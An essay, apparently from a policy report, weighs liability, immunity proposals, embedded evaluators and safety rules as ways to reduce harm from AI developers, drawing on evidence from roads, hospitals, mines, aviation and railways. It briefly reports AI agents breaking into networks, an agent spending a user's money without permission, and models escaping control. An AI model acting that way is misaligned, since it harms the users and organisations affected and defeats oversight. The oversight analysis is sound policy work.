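The law could protect a person who reports a failure and still make the company pay for the harm. The company would then have some reason to discourage its staff from reporting, so the law would have to protect them from retaliation by their employer as well as from state penalties.

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. All three told reporters that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that members of the group had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The former employees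 also warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responds to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Their colleagues may not be able to tell who is right, and on Dekker's account, that uncertainty alone could keep some of them quiet.

### Would immunity make laboratories more open?

Fear of liability could give AI companies a reason to disclose less. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, expects more transparency to help victims in court, because it would expose developers' design choices and show judges what careful companies do.

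Laboratories give reasons other than fear of lawsuits for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions material that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. A company might not admit to fearing lawsuits, but if the stated reasons are the real ones, legal immunity would leave most of the secrecy in place. Developers also disclosed several break-ins by their models in 2026 without any promise of immunity, although the victims were other organisations that might have disclosed the break-ins themselves. California's SB 53 requires reports only of critical incidents, so it does little to make companies disclose near misses.

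Haykel describes two proposals from 2025 to trade immunity for openness. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that passed their audits would gain a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use the systems. In return, developers would have to publish documentation covering areas such as training data, limits and known ways of failing. They would lose the protection if they behaved recklessly or fraudulently.

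The FAA waives the penalty for a particular incident that someone has reported, but not for an accident. Both bills would instead excuse a company from paying for accidents if it had passed an audit or published documents beforehand. The RISE Act would also move responsibility onto the professional who used the system. If the dosing system recommended ten times the right dose and a doctor approved it, the doctor would be liable for the error, not the developer. This is nearly the opposite of what Reason advised, because it keeps the threat of liability on the person using the system and removes it from the people who designed it.

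Haykel also has practical objections. The private auditors under SB 813 would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could shut down a bad auditor but might lack the expertise to recognise one. Because both schemes are voluntary, the most dangerous developers could stay out. It may also be unwise to excuse companies from liability while nobody knows how to make AI agents reliable. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases.

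### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders can also look for failures themselves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

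Anthropic began giving such access in October 2026 to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

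The first results were mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop on that basis, because the science is too young for anyone to rely on private judgment.

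OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The early failures that worry Apollo may occur in these internal models.

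The rules about talking to staff matter most for the argument about blame. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused.

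An engineer with an embarrassing story has less protection than a pilot. NASA removes the names from a pilot's report and can publish what happened. OpenAI may learn before the conversation starts that an engineer wants to talk, and can then withhold part of the story.

The evaluators also work there by invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and partly because Anthropic can withdraw the authority it has given them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. A law could give AI evaluators the same standing and protect the employees who talk to them. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

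## Does liability lower accident rates?

If blame mainly teaches people to hide their mistakes, more liability should not make accidents rarer and might make them more common. The economists' model of care predicts that more liability will make them rarer. Legislatures have unintentionally tested both predictions many times by giving injured people new rights to sue or taking old ones away. Researchers can compare accidents in states that changed their law with accidents in states that did not.

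Schwartz's 1994 survey of this research found a moderate deterrent effect. *Exploring the Domain of Accident Law* (1996), by Don Dewees, David Duff and Michael Trebilcock, reviewed the evidence on traffic, medical, product, environmental and workplace injuries. The evidence that lawsuits prevent accidents was strongest for cars and much weaker for products and pollution. Later studies have added to the evidence on cars without making it much clearer, and most studies of hospitals have found no effect.

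### Roads

Between 1971 and 1976, sixteen American states adopted no-fault car insurance. Under these laws, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash, and the victim can sue only if the injuries are serious enough, such as when medical bills pass a set amount. The laws were meant to reduce legal costs, but they also relieved careless drivers of liability for some of the harm they caused. If liability makes people drive more carefully, traffic deaths should have risen.

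Elisabeth Landes concluded in 1982 that no-fault car insurance laws, which limit lawsuits over accidents, had increased traffic deaths. According to a summary from the same year, the Cato Institute's *The Faults of No-Fault*, she used fatal accident rates in all fifty states from 1967 to 1976. The weakest laws had no clear effect, but among the others, laws that blocked more lawsuits seemed to lead to more deaths. Requiring $500 in medical bills before a victim could sue was associated with about 4 percent more fatal accidents, and requiring $1,500 with more than 10 percent. That pattern is harder to attribute to other causes than a single difference between two groups of states. But the data end only a few years after most of the laws began, and the oil crisis and the national speed limit changed how Americans drove in the middle of the period.

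Other studies of the same laws reached conflicting results. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran Landes's analysis in 1986 with more years of data and got the opposite result. David Loughran of RAND, in a 2001 report covering 1967 to 1989, found no sign that no-fault had increased fatal accidents. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) used data from 1968 to 1994 and found that no-fault had increased them. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports the paper's estimate as a 5.5 to 9.9 percent higher fatality rate.

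Researchers disagree partly because the no-fault states were different to begin with. Those states averaged about 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven, against 2.4 in the other states, so a simple comparison makes no-fault look safe. The answer therefore depends on how researchers adjust for other differences between states such as Massachusetts and Alabama. Cummins and his co-authors adjusted for factors including speeding, alcohol, young drivers and emergency medical services, and for the possibility that a state's accident record influenced its choice of law.

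Another reason is that most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tried to separate the two changes by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but had kept the ordinary right to sue. From 1970 to 1998, no-fault was associated with about 6 percent more deaths. Nationwide, that would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. When they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the two groups of states were slowly diverging for some unrelated reason.

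Cohen and Dehejia also studied what happens when drivers buy insurance, which means somebody else will pay for most of the damage they do. They estimated that each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by 2 percent. The direction fits the theory, but the size is hard to believe. If 1 percent of drivers bought insurance, and they had been involved in 1 percent of deaths, they would have to become three times as dangerous to raise the total by 2 percent. Uninsured drivers may well be riskier than average, as Cohen and Dehejia suggest, but even if they began with three times the average risk, insurance would have to make them two-thirds more dangerous.

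Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed this research in 2015 for Jotwell, a site where law professors write about each other's work. She counted nearly a dozen studies and called the evidence mixed. The most careful American studies tend to find more deaths under no-fault. If the true increase is around 6 percent, liability matters on the roads, but most of drivers' caution has other causes, as one would expect when they could die in the crash themselves.

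### Hospitals and damages caps

Doctors are not physically at risk from their own mistakes the way drivers are, so the threat of lawsuits should matter more to them. Nearly thirty states cap jury awards for pain and suffering, which typically make up more than half of a malpractice award. If fear of lawsuits keeps doctors careful, patients should do worse after a state adopts a cap.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2015) tested this with hospital records from 1977 to 2005. They looked at deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks, admissions that good outpatient care would have avoided, and injuries and complications in childbirth. They found no clear deterioration on any measure. With the full set of statistical controls, they could rule out increases in these outcomes of more than about 1 to 6 percent, depending on the measure.

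But Frakes and Jena do not think this shows that doctors ignore the law. Malpractice courts mostly define proper care as what doctors customarily do, so the law rarely requires the profession to improve. A cap on damages reduces the penalty for falling short of that custom but does not change the custom, just as lowering a speeding fine does not change the speed limit.

Frakes and Jena also studied what happened when about sixteen states began judging doctors by national rather than local practice. In states where care had been poor, this raised the standard, and avoidable admissions fell by 35 to 55 percent compared with other states. The new rule arguably permitted doctors to do less in states where care had been good, but there was little sign that they did. The improvement is surprisingly large given that many doctors had probably never read the legal test, and it rests on the handful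 of states that both changed their rule and started with poor care. In the published version, Frakes and Jena say only that treatment "may improve" when the standard rises.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on damages do harm patients. They compared counts of preventable hospital injuries in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with counts in states that did not. Engstrom reports that an earlier version of the paper used 26 comparison states and put the increase in injuries at 10 to 15 percent. The increase was gradual and did not extend to deaths, so studies that counted deaths, or looked only at the first year or two after a cap, could have missed it.

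Zabinski and Black acknowledge that, with only five states, they can't easily rule out other changes in the hospitals at about the same time. Their counts also come from billing records, which include an injury only if somebody writes it down. If staff become more willing to record mistakes when they fear lawsuits less, recorded injuries would rise even if care stayed the same. Amy Edmondson found more recorded errors in better-managed nursing units, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

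The broadest review, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), covers 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Of the twelve studies of other measures, such as patient safety indicators, five found a significant association in at least some analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

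*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue, objected that the review pooled subtle changes in the law with cruder measures of liability, such as the number of claims or the level of premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no effect. Bad care can also lead to more claims, which would hide any benefit from the lawsuits. And counting studies gives a small, imprecise study that finds no effect the same weight as a large one. The review is strong evidence against a big effect, but not against a modest one.

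A modest effect would not be surprising, because doctors bear very little of the cost of their mistakes. Engstrom cites estimates that about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims receives no payment. Together, these estimates imply that roughly 1.7 percent of negligent injuries lead to any compensation. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums usually do not depend on their own record.

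Without testing, the company selling the dosing system caused an expected $15,000 of harm per hospital, and $3,000 of testing was clearly worth buying. But if only 1.7 percent of victims collect, the company can expect to pay only about $250 per hospital if it doesn't test, so it would skip the tests if it cared only about money.

### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is the medical speciality that people most often credit liability with improving, and the story involves no change in the law. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. In a typical disaster, a breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or a hose came loose, and nobody noticed until the patient's brain had gone without oxygen for several minutes.

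In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect malpractice claims that insurers had closed. The files held medical records, statements from the people in the room and expert opinions, far more than a hospital incident form usually contains. *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps*, published by John Tinker and colleagues in 1989, analyzed about 1,100 of these claims. Reviewers judged that extra monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries, and that two devices would have prevented almost all of those. The pulse oximeter clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows within a few breaths if a breathing tube is in the wrong place.

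The society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, after a group of Harvard hospitals did so, and by 1990 it required the oximeter. Lawsuits raised premiums, which gave anaesthetists a financial reason to look for the cause of their accidents, and the claims files showed them where to look. That doctors could study these records counts against the view that lawsuits only make people hide mistakes. But learning from claims was slow, because each one arrived years after the injury. The files also contained no near misses, only injuries bad enough for somebody to sue.

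The monitors' role in what followed is less certain. Frederick Cheney, who led the claims project, and colleagues reported in *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006) that these injuries made up a steadily smaller share of claims between 1975 and 2000, but the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two devices. Drugs and training were also improving. Accident rates cannot be calculated from claims files alone, because the files do not record how many operations went well.

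### Factories and coal mines

In the early twentieth century, an American worker hurt on the job had to prove that the employer was negligent, and employers had several defences that usually defeated the claim. From the 1910s, states replaced this system with workers' compensation, which is a form of strict liability with limited damages. The employer pays a fixed scale of benefits for any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue.

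Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi produced the most favourable estimate of the effects of workers' compensation in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They compared American workers in the early 1980s in states with more and less generous benefits, and estimated that without the system the workplace death rate would be as much as a third higher. This is one of the largest effects attributed to a liability rule. However, it comes from comparing states and industries at about the same time, and these differ in many ways besides their benefits. Moore and Viscusi also had to extrapolate from differences between existing programmes to a world with none.

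They looked at deaths because deaths are a better guide than minor injuries to how dangerous the work is. Studies of minor injuries often find that higher benefits go with more injuries, partly because a worker with a sore back has more reason to report it when the payment is larger. Larger benefits don't have the same effect on whether a death is reported.

The evidence from coal mining is less encouraging. In *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), Price Fishback found that death rates in the mines rose when coal-mining states first switched to workers' compensation. James Chelius, in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), found that deaths from machinery fell during the same switch.

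The difference probably lies in who could prevent the accident. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine, but a coal miner of the time worked largely alone in a distant part of the mine and saw a supervisor perhaps once a day. He decided whether to stop digging and prop up the roof, and because he was paid by the ton, stopping cost him money. Compensation made an injury somewhat less ruinous for his family. Fishback's explanation is that miners then took a few more risks, and owners found it cheaper to pay for the accidents than to supervise every miner.

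Both historical studies rely on sparse data from a period when mines and factories were changing quickly, and a state that began paying for accidents may also have begun counting them more accurately. Better counting would affect the figures for deaths less than those for injuries, and it would not explain why accident rates in the two industries moved in opposite directions.

### Old aircraft

By the 1980s, American manufacturers of small planes faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier, and Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred product liability claims against manufacturers once a small plane was 18 years old. The act immediately ended this liability for about 65 percent of the fleet. Lawsuits against manufacturers fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

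Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit as an unusually clean natural experiment. Two planes of the same model have the same safety features, but if one is 17 years old and the other 19, only the first owner's family can sue the manufacturer after a crash. The manufacturer designed both planes long ago and can do little about either now, so any sudden change at 18 should come from the people who own and fly them. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Because crashes are rare, they drew half the sample from aircraft that had crashed, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

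When the manufacturer's liability for a plane ended, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to the published estimate Tabarrok gives in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners flew these planes less, flew them less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Much of the reduction seems to come from less flying and safer kinds of flying, which is a change in activity level more than in care.

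This supports the idea behind liability, even though it seems at first to contradict it, because the law moved the cost of accidents from manufacturers to pilots, and the pilots became more cautious. But it undermines the assumption that the manufacturer is always the right party to hold liable. The study cannot show whether liability had made Cessna design safer planes in the first place, because its method holds the design constant. It is also a little odd that pilots who were already risking their lives would become more careful because their families had lost the chance to sue. Perhaps the publicity around the law made owners of old planes realize that nobody else was looking after their safety.

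Evidence that product liability improves design is scarce. Frakes and Jena cite a 2010 review in which Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky generally found no convincing evidence that fear of liability, as opposed to ordinary market pressure, had made products safer. They also estimated that for every dollar victims receive, the system spends about another dollar on lawyers and administration. These doubts about products deserve some weight because they come from Shavell. The review concentrated on widely sold products, whose makers already face pressure from customers and regulators.

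In 2007, Rubin and Shepherd argued that limiting liability saves lives. They compared state laws that restricted lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 with accidental deaths other than those on the roads, and associated the laws with about 24,000 fewer deaths, or roughly 1,200 a year. Lower liability costs might make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and people who cannot sue might be more careful. But reforms that reduced damages when the victim had other insurance were associated with more deaths. The death counts also include many falls, drownings and poisonings that would never have led to a lawsuit, so it is hard to see how the laws could have prevented so many deaths.

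### Where liability worked

Liability has the best record of preventing accidents where the party that pays also controls the precaution. Factory owners could guard their machines and anaesthetists could buy monitors, but colliery owners could not prop up every roof, and the manufacturer of a 19-year-old Cessna could not stop its owner from flying at night. An AI developer is more like the factory owner because it controls the training, testing and release of its model, at least until somebody else modifies the model or connects it to tools the developer never saw.

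Victims also have to know that they have been harmed and by whom. Workers' compensation works well for a crushed hand, because nobody disputes where it happened, but it has always worked badly for cancers, which appear decades later and have many causes. Most injured patients never sue, and many probably do not know that a mistake was made. A patient given a wrong dose that software recommended probably will not know either, but a company is more likely to find out that an AI agent has broken into its network.

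Insurance can preserve the incentive to take care or remove it. A large employer's workers' compensation premium rises and falls with its own accidents, whereas a careless surgeon usually pays the same as a careful one in the same speciality. Landes found some evidence of this effect among drivers, since no-fault did less damage in states where a few insurers dominated the market. She thought these insurers could more easily cooperate to charge careless drivers for the costs they imposed on others.

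Insurers can only match premiums to safety if accidents are common enough to show which firms are careful. A firm with ten employees may go thirty years without a death whether or not it is well run, so an insurer can learn almost nothing from its record, but it can learn from the record of a company with 50,000 employees. Repetition also helped the anaesthetists, since one misplaced tube could be bad luck but a hundred suggest that an alarm is missing. The dosing system would make enough recommendations for both kinds of learning, but a frontier model might escape its developer's control only once, which is too few times for either.

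The medical results may understate what negligence law could do for AI. Malpractice law is unusual in letting the profession set its own standard. In most other fields, American courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care but can decide that the whole industry is careless. Judge Learned Hand did so in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the closer parallel would be the states that raised the standard for doctors, where care seems to have improved, rather than those that capped damages. If courts accepted whatever testing the leading laboratories did, lawsuits would mostly affect companies that did less.

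Almost all of these studies also measure changes in the amount of liability in places where lawsuits were already long established. A doctor in a state that caps damages can still face a ruinous lawsuit, and a driver in a no-fault state can still be sued for a serious injury. Finding that reducing liability has small effects therefore does not show that introducing it has none. AI developers have faced few judgments so far, so their situation is closer to the introduction of liability, which no natural experiment has yet tested in an industry like theirs.

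## Which safety rules have lowered accident rates?

A safety rule usually takes effect on a known date and targets one kind of accident, so researchers can check whether that kind became rarer while others did not. This makes some rules easier to study than liability. But a law requiring an effective device may still achieve little, either because companies would have installed it anyway or because people switch it off.

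The best evidence is on rules about physical equipment. Inspections seem to have a small effect, required procedures have a mixed record, and there is hardly any evidence on whether rules prevent rare disasters.

### Cars and light trucks

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a computer predicts that a car is about to skid. It works so quickly that the driver often doesn't notice. American regulators phased it in from the 2009 model year and required it in all new cars and light trucks from the 2012 model year.

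Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, studied the system for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. For 59 models of car and 54 of light truck (a class that includes vans and SUVs), he compared up to three model years before each model got the system with up to three years after. He counted the fatal crashes that stability control should prevent and compared them with fatal crashes it could hardly have affected, such as those in which another driver hit a stationary car from behind.

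The cars without stability control had 353 fatal rollovers for 1,437 of these comparison crashes, or about 25 per hundred, while the cars with it had 98 for 986, or about 10 per hundred. The rate fell by nearly 60 percent in cars and by 74 percent in light trucks. The system cut fatal single-vehicle crashes overall, excluding those that hit pedestrians or cyclists, by 38 percent in cars and 56 percent in light trucks. Fatal collisions with other vehicles in which the driver was at fault fell by 16 percent for both cars and light trucks.

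These effects are large, and few other explanations fit them. The vehicles were nearly identical, and the crashes that fell most were the ones that begin with a skid. For the rollover figures, Kahane also excluded models that gained rollover airbags at the same time. However, he tested the device rather than the law. Manufacturers first offered stability control on expensive BMWs in the 1998 model year, and many models in the study got it before any rule required it. The law brought the system to cheaper vehicles sooner. NHTSA estimates that stability control saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015, but some of those people would have bought a car with it even without the rule.

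The same problem affects the agency's estimate for all its vehicle standards combined. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, which is more than the number of people who died on American roads that year. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes the statistical model behind these estimates. The model essentially starts with the deaths that occurred and calculates how many more there would have been if the vehicles had lacked seat belts, airbags and other safety features.

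Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, tried to separate what the rules achieved from what manufacturers did voluntarily. They credited the rules with 63 percent of the dollar value of the benefits. If the same share applies to deaths, the rules prevented about 540,000. The equipment cost about $1 trillion over the 52 years, including extra fuel, and the benefits came to $17.3 trillion. Most of that is the value the agency puts on life and health, but avoided medical bills, lost work and other economic losses alone came to $3.7 trillion, more than three times the cost.

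An agency may overestimate the benefits of its own rules, and nobody can observe what manufacturers would have done without them. Consumer ratings also pushed companies to build safer cars, as the IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, points out. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that an earlier agency review credited 31 technologies with reducing deaths, but not antilock brakes. Even if the true number of deaths prevented is half the estimated 540,000, the rules still prevented some 270,000.

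### Couplers and brakes on the railways

In the 1880s, most American railway wagons were joined by a link and pin. The International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, a study from the 1920s, describes how a worker stood between two wagons as they rolled together, guided the link into place with one hand, dropped the pin in with the other, and had to snatch his hand away before the buffers crushed it. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, says that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

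The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers, which lock when two wagons touch, so nobody has to stand between them. It also required brakes that the driver could work from the engine. The penalty was $100 per violation. Congress set a deadline of January 1898, but the regulator granted extensions, and the law did not take full effect until August 1900.

The table uses McDonald's figures for trainmen hurt while coupling and uncoupling.

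| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1896 | 162,876 | 157 | 6,457 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

The timing is the best evidence that the law mattered. The injury rate fell by 60 percent between 1899 and 1901, just as the final deadline passed, and it stayed down. Deaths were less consistent, with 141 in 1902 but 269 in 1904. Counting from 1893, as people often do, is also a little misleading, because deaths fell by about two-fifths the next year, when the deadline was still far off and a depression had cut traffic.

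Other railway accidents did not show the same decline. The International Labour Office found that between 1893 and 1902, non-fatal coupling accidents fell from 12.9 to 2.5 per thousand employees, while the rate for all non-fatal accidents rose from 36 to 42. Better reporting may have caused some of the rise, but if so, it would also have made the fall in coupling accidents look smaller than it was.

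Britain is a useful comparison because its railways did not adopt automatic couplers in this period. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates from coupling for both countries. Between 1889 and 1901 the American rate fell 55 percent, from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen, while the British rate fell 21 percent, from 0.94 to 0.74. The American rate had started much higher, and the new equipment brought it roughly level with the British rate.

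American companies began fitting the new couplers and brakes after 1888, because they raised productivity as well as safety, and would probably have fitted many more even without the Act. But railways constantly hauled each other's wagons, so a coupler was of limited use if it didn't fit those of other companies. States had passed conflicting laws, and the industry came to want a single federal standard. The Act set the same requirement and deadline for every company, which no company could have arranged alone.

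Liability can't explain much of the improvement. Aldrich says a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before Congress strengthened workers' claims in 1908, and about $2,000 afterwards. The Act did make lawsuits easier, though. Railways could often defeat a claim by arguing that the worker had accepted the danger, and the Act removed that defence if the equipment was illegal. In 1908 the Supreme Court also stopped railways from escaping liability by showing that they had taken reasonable care of their equipment.

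Congress passed more equipment rules for locomotives and wagons over the following years, but Aldrich thinks they achieved little in total because they dealt with fairly minor risks. Few of them addressed a hazard like coupling, which had caused 44 percent of all casualties among trainmen in 1893 and for which engineers already had a remedy.

### Peltzman's objection

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that the usual estimates of lives saved by vehicle safety rules ignore how drivers respond. If seat belts make a crash less dangerous, drivers have less reason to avoid one and may drive faster. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he concluded that drivers had taken more risks since vehicle regulation began. In the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would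 have been without the rules. The assistant compared that estimate with the actual rate and found no benefit. By Peltzman's account, more deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

Drivers may plausibly take more risks when they wear seat belts, but the increase would have to be very large to cancel the benefit for the people in the car. A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a serious crash by about 45 percent. If belted drivers crashed 10 percent more often, their own risk would still fall by about 40 percent. They would need to crash 82 percent more often to lose the whole benefit. Pedestrians gain nothing from the belt and are exposed to any extra crashes, so a researcher looking for the effect should study them.

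Peltzman's result has not held up well. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the equipment seemed much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

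The seat belt laws that American states passed from the 1980s made a better test possible. Comparing places with high and low belt use is unreliable, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) instead examined how belt use and deaths changed when states changed their laws. They found that wearing belts reduced traffic deaths, but saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated. They found no significant support for Peltzman's theory.

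Anderson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study of seat belt laws with data up to 2019, and the result held, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The stricter state laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among occupants. In a similar test of stability control, Kahane found a 4.7 percent increase in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the vehicle, but the increase was not statistically significant.

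Offsetting is probably worst when people notice the protection and can use it to get something they want. Researchers in Munich in the 1980s followed a taxi fleet in which only some cars had antilock brakes. Drivers with the brakes crashed about as often as the others, and observers who didn't know which cars had them rated those drivers as riskier. They apparently used the better brakes to get around town faster. Drivers can hardly do the same with a system they don't notice. Like the taxi drivers, an AI company that trusts its network isolation might run experiments it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

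### Child-resistant caps

In 1970 Congress let regulators require packaging that young children cannot easily open. Regulators applied the rule to aspirin in 1972 and to most prescription medicines in 1974. The rule is a performance standard. Manufacturers test the package on a panel of young children, most of whom must fail to open it, and on a panel of adults, most of whom must succeed.

In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist Kip Viscusi found no sign that child-resistant caps had reduced aspirin poisonings beyond a decline already under way. Many people found the caps such a nuisance that they left them off. The share of aspirin poisonings that involved an open bottle rose from 41 percent in 1972 to 49 percent in 1978. Poisonings from other painkillers, which did not yet need the caps, also increased. Viscusi argued that the caps made parents feel safe and therefore less careful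 with medicines in general, and he estimated that this carelessness caused about 3,500 extra poisonings a year. But other painkillers were also replacing aspirin in those years, which could explain some of the increase. Viscusi tried to allow for that, but it is hard to do precisely.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the rule, reached a much more favourable conclusion in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1996. He studied deaths of children under five from prescription medicines between 1964 and 1992, adjusting for how much medicine people took and for the long-term decline in accidental deaths. He estimated that the caps had reduced the death rate by about 45 percent, preventing about 460 deaths after 1974. In a later study of aspirin, which Viscusi had examined most closely, Rodgers estimated a reduction of about a third.

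Both could be right, because one counted poisonings and the other counted deaths. A toddler who needs ten minutes to open a bottle may swallow two tablets instead of twenty before a parent walks in. The child still counts as a poisoning but probably survives. Rodgers's estimate also depends on a guess about how fast deaths would have fallen without the caps, at a time when treatment for poisoning was improving. But the estimated reduction is 45 percent, so it could be somewhat too high and the caps would still have reduced deaths.

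The open bottles Viscusi described are still evidence of a real fault in child-resistant caps. People have a reason to defeat a precaution that gets in their way, as happened with Uber's emergency brake. In 1995 regulators changed the adult test so that people aged 50 to 70 had to be able to open the packages, partly because so many older people had been leaving the caps off.

### Inspections and publicity

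Inspectors usually go to workplaces where accidents have already happened. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year whether or not it is inspected, so a simple comparison can wrongly credit the inspection for the improvement. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), an outline of a proposed trial, warns that even statistical matching can give highly inaccurate results for this reason.

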